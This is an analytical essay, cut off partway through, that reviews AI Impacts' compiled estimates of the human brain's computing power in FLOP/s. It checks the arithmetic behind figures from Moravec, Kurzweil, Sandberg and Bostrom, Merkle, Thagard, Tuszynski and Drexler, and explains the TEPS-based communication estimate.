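# AI Impacts' compilation of estimates of the brain's computing power

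## What AI Impacts collected and how its range changed

*Brain performance in FLOPS* is a web page that collects published estimates of how much computing power it would take to do what the human brain does. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, first posted it in 2015. The estimates run from 10^12 to 10^28 floating point operations per second (FLOPS), a range of sixteen orders of magnitude.

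A floating point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. The number of these operations a machine can do per second, abbreviated FLOP/s (or FLOPS by AI Impacts), measures how fast it does arithmetic. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts a V100 chip costing about $10,000 at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s and the billion-dollar supercomputer Fugaku at about 4×10^17. Matching the brain would take a hundredth of a V100 on the lowest estimate AI Impacts collected and 25 billion Fugakus on the highest.

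The brain's parts are easier to count than its operations. The summaries in AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* give about 10^11 neurons, the cells that process and pass on signals, and 1.8–3.2×10^14 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another. A neuron signals by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, and AI Impacts' best guess is that an average neuron does this 0.1 to 2 times a second. Multiplying synapses by spikes gives between 2×10^13 and 6×10^14 signals crossing synapses each second. If a computer could stand in for each signal with a single operation, 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s would be roughly enough. But it is hard to know whether it could. AI Impacts explains in a companion page, *Brain performance in TEPS*, that nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, so it is unclear what to count as an operation.

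In Filan's 2021 podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace, who runs AI Impacts, said that questions such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct are too hard to answer directly. The group therefore keeps splitting them into smaller questions until it reaches some it can answer, such as how good cotton gins were just before Eli Whitney's. Each page opens with a takeaway, which the rest of the page supports, so that readers can stop after the first lines. On the brain page, the takeaway is the range, and the warnings come below it. The Future of Life Institute's grant page *AI Impacts* lists a recommended $49,310 for the project and names Grace, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as primary investigator.

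### Why forecasters wanted a figure for the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil both forecast the arrival of human-level AI partly by asking when affordable computers would match the brain. The forecast date depends on the trend in the price of computing and on the brain's computing power. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) assumed that computing per dollar improved tenfold about every four years, so an estimate of the brain's computing power that was wrong by a factor of ten would shift the date by about four years.

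Grace did not assume that enough hardware would produce human-level AI by itself. At one extreme, the brain might use easy algorithms, so that the first people to assemble enough hardware could roughly match it after a little effort. At the other, it might rely on important algorithms we don't know, and making up for them with brute force would take an enormous amount of hardware. She thought most possibilities lay between these extremes, and concluded that human-level AI was disproportionately likely to arrive when brain-equivalent hardware did. To estimate when that would be, she wanted to know the price of hardware, how fast it was falling, how much anyone would pay, and how much hardware it takes to do a brain's work. The compilation provides estimates of the last quantity.

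AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines hardware as "human-level" when machines can perform as many computations as a human brain, under some natural reading of the brain as performing computations, at no greater cost than running a human brain. Combining this hardware with software that uses it as efficiently as the brain does would produce human-level AI. The obvious weak point of this approach is its reliance on such software. Carlsmith calls this the basic objection to forecasts from hardware alone, and says Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized it and offered further arguments to answer it.

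A commenter below AI Impacts' page argues that FLOP/s is a meaningless measurement for a brain, because the computing power needed to emulate a system can be a poor guide to how much computing the system does. For example, simulating three large molecules and a couple of thousand smaller ones around them in real time takes a powerful computer, even though the molecules do nothing that anyone would call calculation. An old Zilog Z80 processor does real calculation, but a cheap embedded chip can emulate it perfectly.

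That objection works only against the claim that the brain "performs" some number of FLOP/s. A forecaster can instead ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's work. Carlsmith frames his own report this way, and says that his estimates do not depend on the brain doing anything like floating point arithmetic. He does accept that FLOP/s alone are not enough, because a computer must also store information and move it where it is needed, so he assumes that memory and communication are adequate. AI Impacts' headline is also about what is "needed to replicate the human brain's relevant activities", but the page does not specify which activities are relevant. An author who thinks the relevant activity is recognising a face will arrive at a very different number from one who thinks it is the chemistry inside each neuron.

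### The page as it stands

AI Impacts states directly below the range that it has not investigated the brain's performance in FLOP/s in detail and has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. The page then presents three groups of entries.

The first comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which studies what it would take to run a detailed software model that reproduces a brain's behaviour. AI Impacts quotes three of their figures, 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, one for each of the levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. It also reproduces their table summarising other people's estimates. AI Impacts has not reviewed those estimates and warns that some of them "do not appear superficially credible to us".

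The second group has one entry, from K. Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems built for narrow tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar work. He concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s. For the third, AI Impacts itself took an estimate of the brain's speed in TEPS (traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer moves information between the points of a large network) and converted it to 0.9–33.7×10^16 FLOP/s.

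AI Impacts lists the estimates by source, which obscures a difference in method. Sandberg and Bostrom's three figures estimate the computing power needed to copy the brain's workings, each at a chosen level of detail. Drexler's is an upper bound on the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. The figures of 10^25 and "less than 10^15" could therefore both be correct, though a reader who sees them a few lines apart will naturally assume that the sources disagree by ten orders of magnitude. A metabolic simulation of a brain might well need 10^25 FLOP/s even if a well-designed program could do the same person's job with a ten-billionth of that.

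AI Impacts offers no best estimate in the compilation and gives no entry more weight than another. For its 2017 timeline, however, it used the TEPS-based range as its narrower estimate of the brain's computing power, and put 60% of the weight on the narrower estimates and 40% on a much broader set.

The two ends of the headline range, 10^12 and 10^28, must come from the reproduced table, which AI Impacts did not check and partly disbelieves. Neither number appears in the text of any of the three groups, where the figures lie between Drexler's 10^15 and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^25.

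### The five figures of 2015

The range used to be narrower. Grace's post of 4 April 2015 worked with five figures from three sources.

| Source | Original figure | In FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 100 million MIPS | 3×10^13 |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 10^16 calculations per second | 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neural network | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 FLOP/s | 10^22 |
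| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 FLOP/s | 10^25 |

Kurzweil's figure needed no arithmetic, because Grace treated one of his calculations as roughly one floating point operation. Moravec's did. He had written in 2009 that emulating the 1,500-gram human brain would take 100 million MIPS. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed that counts instructions of every kind, so it does not translate directly into FLOP/s. Grace used a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had found among real computers, with MFLOPS meaning millions of FLOP/s:

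MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

Raising Moravec's 100 million (10^8) MIPS to the power 0.89 gives 10^7.12, or about 1.3×10^7. Multiplying by 2.3 gives about 3.0×10^7 MFLOPS, which is 3.0×10^13 FLOP/s.

Grace had to correct the formula before using it. Sandberg and Bostrom's text has FLOPS on the left-hand side, but she judged from their graph that they meant MFLOPS. She was surely right, since the printed formula would put Moravec's estimate for the brain at thirty million FLOP/s, a million times too low. The conversion itself matters much less, because counting each instruction as one floating point operation would have given 10^14, only about three times higher. Grace thought it "plenty of precision" to know that the two units are roughly comparable. The formula describes computers, though, and there is no particular reason a brain should have the same mix of instructions and arithmetic.

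### How the range grew

AI Impacts first published the compilation between 26 and 28 July 2015. Its archive lists the page just after *Index of articles about hardware* (2015), which is dated 26 July, and before a post dated 28 July. An automatic link notice under Grace's April post shows that the new page linked to that post.

*Costs of human-level hardware*, the next AI Impacts item in the archive, puts the brain between 10^13.5 and 10^25 FLOP/s and lists the compilation as a main article on the subject. These are the lowest and highest of Grace's five figures, since 10^13.5 is just over 3×10^13. AI Impacts (2016), a page on the world's total computing capacity published that February, gives the same range for the brain, the equivalent of 3×10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, and gives 10^18 as "the median estimate we know of."

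The median of Grace's five estimates is 10^18, the same as the median on the 2016 page. The lowest and highest values also match, so AI Impacts was very probably still using the April list. This is an inference, because the 2016 page doesn't list the estimates behind its median.

A blog post from December 2017 supports it a little. Bayesian Investor (2017) reported taking "the middle three estimates" from those that AI Impacts had compiled and gave their range as 10^16 to 10^22, which matches the middle three of Grace's five. However, the blogger attached prices of $1,000 and $1 billion an hour to the two ends, the same prices as in Grace's April post, and so may have been reading that post and not the compilation. If so, the remark confirms the list of five but not what the compilation contained at the end of 2017.

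I would not put much trust in the median.

Three of the five figures come from one study, by Sandberg and Bostrom, which gives a figure for each of three levels of detail. At most one of those levels can be right. If the list included only one of these figures, the median would fall from 10^18 to Kurzweil's 10^16, whichever one was kept. AI Impacts divided the world's computing capacity by 10^18 and calculated that it was enough for 200 to 1,500 extra human minds. Dividing by 10^16 would have given 20,000 to 150,000.

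AI Impacts later widened the range to the present 10^12 to 10^28, dropped the separate entries for Moravec and Kurzweil, and left out any median. The compilation does not give a date for the change. Its Drexler entry has "2018" in the heading, but the footnote cites his report *Reframing Superintelligence* as a 2019 work, so the footnote dates from 2019 or later. AI Impacts could have widened the range at another time, because Drexler's figure and the TEPS conversion both fit inside the old range and would not have moved its ends.

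The range grew by about one and a half orders of magnitude at the bottom and three at the top because AI Impacts included more old estimates, not because of any new finding about the brain. If both ends come from the reproduced table, they moved because of material that Sandberg and Bostrom had already gathered in 2008.

AI Impacts did not update its other pages to match. The 2016 capacity page, last updated in April 2020 and now marked as out of date, keeps the old range and the median. *Costs of human-level hardware* still multiplies 10^13.5 and 10^25 by a 2015 price to estimate that a brain-equivalent machine costs between $100,000 and $3×10^16. At the same price, the compilation's current range would give a cost between $3,000 and $3×10^19.

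## The estimates taken from Sandberg and Bostrom

Most of the figures in the compilation come from two tables in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The demand table gives their own estimates of the processing an emulation would need at each level of detail. The survey table lists other people's estimates for the brain. Nearly every processing figure in the two tables is a product of a few round numbers, so the figures are easy to check, and several are wrong.

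### What each level of detail costs

Nobody knows how finely an emulation has to copy the brain's workings. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is some level between the atom and the whole brain below which the details stop mattering individually. They call this scale separation. Computers have it, so someone can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits without modelling the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain also lacked scale separation.

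Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their scale of eleven levels from one that John Fiala introduced at their workshop. They estimate the processing a level requires by multiplying the number of things a model must track by the operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. They give no processing figure for the two coarsest levels or for level 11, quantum interactions.

| Level | What the model adds | Things to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Stated total (FLOP/s) |
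|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes and changing synapses | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ions (electrophysiology) | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Small molecules (metabolome) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
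| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

At level 5 the model divides each neuron into compartments, short stretches of the cell with their own voltage and ion concentrations. Updating 10^15 compartments 10^4 times a second, with 10^3 operations per update, takes 10^22 FLOP/s. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments and tracks about a hundred chemicals in each, so there are 10^18 concentrations to update. With the same update rate and operations per update, this takes 10^25 FLOP/s.

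The two rows count operations slightly differently. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10^3 operations for all ten variables in a level 5 compartment together, but 10^3 for each concentration at level 6. They also label the level 5 figure as 10^3 "per ms", and since a second has only 10^3 milliseconds, that reading would give 10^21.

Level 4 contains an arithmetic error. Its factors multiply to 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19, ten times the stated 10^18. The error is probably in the total, because Sandberg and Bostrom use 10^15 connections again when they work out the memory a level 4 emulation needs. However, 10^14 connections would give the stated total, and that number is close to the 1.4×10^14 synapses that AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Correcting the total would raise the 2016 median from 10^18 to 10^19.

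Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable" but say that a tenfold difference moves the date of emulation by only about five years. The choice of emulation level matters far more. On their supercomputer trend, a million dollars would buy enough processing power for level 4 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2044. On their slower trend for ordinary computers, the years are 2042 and 2087.

Even the level 4 total is more than a thousand times the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, mainly because the model recalculates every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal is crossing it. Updating a connection only when a spike arrives might save most of that work.

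### The workshop poll

AI Impacts quotes levels 4, 5 and 6 because of an informal poll on how much detail emulation would require. The poll took place at a two-day workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom, who thank thirteen participants by name, report that the consensus "appeared to be" levels 4 to 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, although mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is particular to one person's brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture the full contribution of ion channels and chemical messengers.

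This is weak support for a range of seven orders of magnitude, and later work has relied on it. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. He drew the required level of emulation at random around detailed electrophysiology, based on the workshop consensus, and took the processing demands from the 2008 table. The median arrival date was 2064, assuming emulation ever arrives.

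Because of the poll, the compilation also leaves out levels 9 and 10, which need 10^30 and 10^43 FLOP/s and would have widened its range from sixteen orders of magnitude to thirty-one. Leaving out level 10 was reasonable, since it had no support in the poll. However, Sandberg and Bostrom also class the 10^28 estimate at the top of AI Impacts' range as level 10.

### Thirteen figures from other sources

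The survey table has eighteen rows. Five give only a memory capacity. One of these is 10^8432 bits, which Sandberg and Bostrom note is far beyond the physical limit on how much information matter can hold. The other thirteen rows give a processing figure. Sandberg and Bostrom converted units to FLOP/s "whenever possible", but did so for only four. The rest are in bits, terabytes, instructions, synaptic operations or plain "operations" per second.

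Most of the thirteen estimates multiply the number of connections between neurons by how often each is active. Kurzweil did this in 1999, and Freitas, Bostrom, Dix, Malickas, Seitz and Fiala made similar calculations. One estimate, for which Sandberg and Bostrom name no author, counts compartments. The philosopher Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, counted proteins. The physicist Tuszynski (2006), in a lecture printed in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, counted parts of the protein tubes inside neurons. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, and Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, scaled up from the retina. Merkle also made a separate estimate from the brain's energy use.

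| Method | Source | Calculation | Figure in the survey table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Freitas | 10^10 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 10 per second | 10^14 bits/s |
| Connections | Kurzweil | 10^11 × 10^3 × 200 | 2×10^16 FLOP/s |
| Connections | Dix | 10^10 × 10^4 × 100 | 10^16 synaptic operations/s |
| Connections | Bostrom | 10^11 × 5×10^3 × 100, at 5 bits per signal | 10^17 operations/s |
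| Connections | Malickas | 10^11 × 10^2–10^4 × 10^2–10^3 | 10^15–10^18 synaptic operations/s |
| Connections | Fiala | 10^14 synapses, updated every 10 milliseconds | 256,000 terabytes/s |
| Connections | Seitz | 5–20×10^10 × 2×10^4 shared synapses × 40 | 2×10^12 synaptic operations/s |
| Compartments | No author named | 10^11 × 10^4 × 1,200 | 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s |
| Molecules | Thagard | 10^17 proteins × 10^6 links | 10^23 FLOP/s |
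| Molecules | Tuszynski | 10^19 bytes × 10^9 changes per second | 10^28 FLOP/s |
| Retina | Merkle | 10^10 for the retina × 10^2–10^4 | 10^12–10^14 operations/s |
| Retina | Moravec | 1,000 MIPS for the retina × 10^5 | 10^8 MIPS |
| Energy | Merkle | 10 watts ÷ 5×10^-15 joules | 2×10^15 operations/s |

Five of these thirteen rows come from people who took part in the roadmap or its workshop (one each from Bostrom, Fiala and Freitas, and two from Merkle), so the survey is less independent of the poll than it looks.

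### Counting connections

Kurzweil, for example, multiplied 100 billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection: 10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2×10^16. Thagard reads the 200 as a firing rate. If so, it is very high, since AI Impacts' best guess for the average neuron is 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Using AI Impacts' rate in Kurzweil's formula gives 10^13 to 2×10^14. The other authors' rates run from 10 a second for Freitas to 1,000 at the top of Malickas's range, and they assume between 100 and 20,000 synapses per neuron. These choices account for most of the spread among the estimates based on counting connections.

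Seitz's figure of 2×10^12 looks like a mistake. His smallest neuron count, 50 billion, with 20,000 synapses per neuron, gives 10^15 synapses, or half that if "shared" means that two neurons share each one. At 40 Hz, the halved count gives 2×10^16 synaptic operations per second, which has the same leading digit as the stated figure but is ten thousand times larger. His assumptions therefore imply an estimate close to Kurzweil's and Dix's, whether the error was his or Sandberg and Bostrom made it in copying him.

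The row without an author lists 14 bytes of data for each of 10^15 compartments, which comes to 1.12×10^17 bits, but it gives the total memory as 1.12×10^28 bits. Its processing rate of 1,200 FLOP/s per compartment also looks a thousand times too low, because the demand table lists about 10^3 operations per compartment per *millisecond* for much the same kind of model. At 1,200 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, the total would be 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s.

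### Scaling up from the retina

Merkle and Moravec started from the retina, whose function researchers understand fairly well, so they didn't have to guess how much computation a synapse does. The retina detects edges and motion and sends the results down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Programmers know roughly how much computation a computer needs to detect the same things.

Moravec estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina's million detections, ten times a second, therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The survey table mistakenly attributes this figure to "neurons". Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he arrived at 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier version in which he scaled up by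 the number of neurons instead and got 10^13 operations per second. Both versions start from 10^9 for the retina, so his total rose tenfold only because he changed how he measured the brain's size.

Merkle assumed 100 additions per detection, done 100 times a second for each of the million fibres, which makes 10^10 additions per second for the retina. He compared the retina's 10^8 nerve cells with the brain's 10^10 to 10^12 and concluded that the brain was 100 to 10,000 times larger. The product is 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, and the lower figure is the bottom of AI Impacts' range.

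There is little reason to keep that figure, the lowest in the compilation. It is based on the brain having only 10^10 neurons. With the 10^11 that AI Impacts uses elsewhere, Merkle's method gives 10^13. After comparing all his methods, Merkle put the brain's raw power between 10^13 and 10^16, so the figure is a tenth of his lower bound.

A more general weakness of the retina method is that the rest of the brain may do more or less computation per neuron or cubic centimetre than the retina does. Like Drexler's bound, the method estimates the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks (a task-performance estimate, in Carlsmith's terms), not to emulate the brain.

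### Dividing by the energy of a signal

Merkle's energy estimate asks how many signals the brain can afford. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and an impulse travels by jumping from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a small electrical capacitor, formed by the gap and the sheathed stretch next to it. Merkle put its capacitance at 9×10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts:

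energy per jump = ½ × 9×10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5×10^-15 joules

The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful computation. That is enough for at most 2×10^15 jumps per second, at 5×10^-15 joules per jump.

Merkle needed the distance between synapses to convert jumps into synapse operations. Textbooks did not give it, so he estimated it from the fact that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. At a millisecond per synapse, the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It travels perhaps 100 millimetres, so it passes about one synapse per millimetre. One jump is therefore roughly one synapse operation.

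That last step is rough, but Merkle thought the limit on jumps unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The limit is also consistent with AI Impacts' later counts, which give at most 6×10^14 synaptic signals a second. But when Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second, he got 10^16, five times the limit he calculated from the brain's energy budget. The method cannot determine how much arithmetic is needed to replace each signal. If it takes a hundred floating point operations, replacing 2×10^15 signals a second requires 2×10^17 FLOP/s.

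### Counting molecules

The two highest figures in the survey table come from authors who thought that neurons compute with their molecules. Thagard, who made the fuller case, argued that proteins inside a cell can act as switches and that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. Hormones reach neurons that share no synapse with the cells that released them, and nitric oxide spreads to many neurons at once. These chemicals shape emotion, and people whose brain damage cuts their reasoning off from their emotions make very poor decisions even when their verbal and mathematical abilities are intact. Thagard concluded that a model of only electrical signals leaves out something that affects thought.

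His number is much less well supported than his argument. He multiplied a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons and wrote 10^17, when the answer is 10^20. He then supposed that each neuron might influence a million others through hormones, though he said he did not know how to estimate this, and multiplied to get 10^23 calculations per second. He did not specify how often a protein calculates, so he tacitly assumed once per second. Correcting the multiplication raises his estimate to 10^26.

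Tuszynski's estimate of 10^28 operations per second is based on microtubules, protein tubes that stiffen a cell and serve as tracks for carrying materials around it. Microtubules are built from pairs of tubulin molecules, called dimers. Each dimer has two protruding tails that can stand up or lie down, which gives four states. Tuszynski multiplied these by four states for the position of an electron and two for the dimer's chemical energy, for a total of 32. With 13 dimers in a ring and 1,250 rings in a microtubule, Tuszynski reached about 100 kilobytes per microtubule and a gigabyte per neuron. Ten billion neurons then hold 10^19 bytes, and if all of it changes every nanosecond, the result is 10^28.

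The 100 kilobytes comes from treating 32 states as 32 bits. Five bits are enough to distinguish 32 states, so a microtubule would hold about 10 kilobytes and the total would be nearer 10^27. More seriously, Tuszynski counts every change of state as a floating point operation. By his figures, a single neuron performs 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the supercomputer Fugaku.

Some research supports the idea that microtubules take part in signalling. Priel, Tuszynski and Woolf (2005), in *Transitions in Microtubule C-termini conformations as a possible Dendritic signaling phenomenon*, modelled how microtubules' C-terminal tails move between states. *Electrodynamic signaling by the dendritic cytoskeleton* offers the working hypothesis that microtubules and other protein filaments influence the ion channels that control a neuron's electrical activity. But Georgiev and Glazebrook (2007), in *Conformational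 Dynamics and Thermal Cones of C-terminal Tubulin Tails in Neuronal Microtubules*, found that the coupling between neighbouring tails is a hundred million times weaker than the energy of random thermal motion, which rules out waves of tail movements passing along the tube. They think a neuron's electrical activity does move the tails, and that this helps to regulate transport.

Sandberg and Bostrom object that if there were this much computing power below the level of the neuron, a large brain would seem unnecessary, especially as neurons use a lot of energy. The objection is sharper when put in terms of energy. Irreversibly erasing one bit at body temperature must release at least about 3×10^-21 joules of heat. A brain that erased 10^28 bits a second would therefore give off at least 30 megawatts, and even Thagard's 10^23 would require at least 300 watts, whereas the brain actually uses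 25 watts. This limit doesn't apply to changes of state that erase nothing. Heat constantly causes such changes in molecules, but these thermal changes are poor evidence of computation.

Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would very likely have to include undiscovered chemical messengers. They expect these to add little to the computing power required, because a model can track a chemical's concentration without following each molecule, and much of the brain's chemistry changes slowly. Thagard himself says that some of these chemicals act over hours or days. Someone building an emulation could therefore accept most of his argument and still need far less than 10^23 FLOP/s.

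Without Thagard and Tuszynski, the remaining eleven rows range from 10^12 to about 10^18, or six orders of magnitude, if an instruction, a synaptic operation and a bit each count as roughly one floating point operation. Correcting Seitz's figure does not narrow the range, because Merkle's 10^12 is even lower. Correcting the row without an author would widen the range to nine orders of magnitude, but that row describes a level 5 simulation and belongs with the demand table. Without that row, the highest figure is essentially Malickas's 10^18, which requires every neuron to have 10,000 synapses, all active a thousand times a second.

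## The estimates from task comparisons and from communication speed

The compilation's other two entries are Drexler's bound of 10^15 FLOP/s and AI Impacts' own estimate of 0.9–33.7×10^16 FLOP/s. Drexler starts from the computing power used by programs that do tasks people can also do, and AI Impacts starts from the number of signals that neurons send one another.

### Drexler's comparisons

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied much the same reasoning as Moravec's retina estimate to tasks that artificial neural networks had recently learned. If a program does a narrow task about as well and as fast as a person, and we know what fraction of the brain's activity the task uses, then dividing the program's FLOP/s by that fraction gives an estimate for the whole brain.

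Drexler sets this out as a comparison with a machine of 10^15 FLOP/s, or one petaFLOP/s, which was roughly what $150,000 bought in 2017:

R = (task's share of the brain's activity) ÷ (task's share of the machine's capacity)

R is the number of brains the machine is equivalent to. He uses "the brain's activity" to mean what is available for tasks at a given moment, excluding the formation of long-term memories.

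Drexler's image example uses Inception, a Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second, which is 10^-5 of the machine's capacity. The visual cortex, which handles sight, makes up more than 10% of the brain. Drexler supposes that work like Inception's would take about 1% of the visual cortex, or 10^-3 of the brain. R is then 10^-3 ÷ 10^-5 = 100, which gives an estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain. He uses the same method for speech recognition and translation.

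| Task | Program's cost at human speed (FLOP/s) | Supposed share of the brain | Implied figure for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 10^10 | 10^-3 | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 10^-3 | 10^12 |
| Translating sentences | 10^11 | 10^-2 | 10^13 |

As a cross-check, he adds Moravec's retina estimate, which gives an R of about 10. All four comparisons put the brain between 10^12 and 10^14 FLOP/s. The compilation records only "less than one petaFLOPS", so its readers can't tell that Drexler's estimates are 10 to 1,000 times lower than that bound.

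As with the retina, nobody has to decide how much arithmetic a spike is worth.

### How much of the brain does "the same" task?

Nobody has measured the shares in the third column. Drexler calls them uncertain and ambiguous, and invites readers to substitute their own. For the early stages of vision, he thinks it would be hard to defend a share above 0.1 or below 0.001, which would put the brain between 10^11 and 10^13 FLOP/s. His worked example uses 0.001, the value in that range least favourable to his conclusion. The estimate for the brain would reach 10^15 FLOP/s only if the work Inception does took just a hundred-thousandth of the brain, or about a ten-thousandth of the visual cortex.

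That is more plausible than it sounds. Inception labels still photographs, while the visual cortex also follows moving objects, judges distances and helps to guide the hands, over a wide field of view. Drexler accepts that the network resembles the brain less after the early stages, and that attention and feedback from later stages affect even the early ones. No patch of cortex only classifies photographs, so there is no region whose size could be measured for the comparison. In a test that Carlsmith cites, an Inception network allowed five guesses per photograph missed the right label 6.8% of the time, and a person missed it about 5% of the time. These similar scores don't show that the two do similar amounts of processing, because the person could have taken in far more of each scene.

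Estimates for the retina suggest how large the error could be. Moravec's 10^9 operations a second covers detecting edges and movement. Carlsmith estimated that newer networks, which predict the firing of the retina's output cells, would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. He suspects they use more computing than the retina's job requires. Still, if the answer can change by a factor of 10,000 or more depending on what counts as the retina's task, it is possible that the answer for the visual cortex could change by a factor of 100, which is enough to get from 10^13 to 10^15.

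The choice of program also affects the estimate, though less. Carlsmith gives about 10^10 FLOP per image for ResNet-152, another image classifier, compared with roughly 10^9 for Inception. Using ResNet-152 in Drexler's calculation would raise the estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14.

Drexler responds to doubts about any one share by pointing out that his comparisons agree. He argues that for the brain to exceed 10^15, several substantial tasks would all have to take an implausibly small part of it. This argument would be stronger if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because the same person guessed all three shares in the table. The tasks are also ones that neural networks could do by 2017, which favours tasks that need little computing. A task that needed a thousand times more could not have been included, because no program was doing it yet.

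Drexler measures the share of the brain that a task uses by volume of cortex, but a region that is busy with a task accounts for more of the brain's activity than its volume suggests. Correcting this error would raise the shares and lower the estimates for the brain, which would strengthen his case.

The estimates cover performing tasks, not learning them. Training the image and speech networks took around 10^19 FLOP each, or about three hours on the petaFLOP/s machine, and training the translation network took about 10^21 FLOP, or twelve days. Drexler points out that developers need to train a network only once and can then run any number of copies. A system that had to keep learning as it worked, as a person does, would need some extra capacity that his figures don't include.

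Drexler makes a good case that 10^15 FLOP/s is *probably* enough to run programs that do what the brain does, if someone can write them. This figure isn't an upper bound in the sense that Merkle's energy limit is, because the right share could be a thousand times smaller without contradicting any physical or biological fact.

### Measuring the brain's communication

AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain moves information around rather than how much it computes. Grace (2015) announced this method that May in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, a month after her post on the five older figures.

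The unit, TEPS (traversed edges per second), comes from the Graph 500 benchmark, which began ranking computers in 2010. A graph is a set of points with links, or edges, between some of them. The computer builds a very large random graph and picks 64 starting points. From each one it visits every point one link away, then every point two links away, and so on, recording how it reached each point. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. The task involves almost no arithmetic. The computer spends its time fetching data from scattered places in memory or from other processors, which is what slows large computers down on many real problems.

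AI Impacts thought the brain's communication was easier to measure than its computation, because spikes seem to carry most long-distance messages and the information in a spike is fairly easy to estimate. Communication may also limit what the brain can do. AI Impacts estimates that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy, and argues that evolution would have put those resources elsewhere if communication were not valuable. The group also expected specially designed chips to speed up computation much more than communication, so a forecast based on communication would be less likely to go out of date.

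AI Impacts also hoped its estimate in traversed edges per second (TEPS) would be a "relatively independent complement" to those of Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom, but it is only partly independent. A synapse that passes on a signal counts as one traversed edge, so the brain's TEPS is the number of synapses multiplied by how often each is active. Kurzweil's calculation and most of the others in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey use the same multiplication. AI Impacts added a more careful estimate of the firing rate and a conversion factor taken from real computers.

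### Synapses times spikes

AI Impacts estimated that the brain has 1.8–3.2×10^14 synapses. It knew of no convincing counts outside the neocortex, so it scaled up the neocortex's count of about 1.4×10^14. The neocortex has about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so the multiplier is 1.3 if synapses are proportional to volume and 2.3 if they are proportional to energy use.

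The firing rate also comes from energy. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) uses a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, who worked out how many spikes the neocortex can afford. The answer was 0.16 a second for the average neuron, and probably not much more than 1. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends this to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate:

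average rate = 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.29 spikes per second

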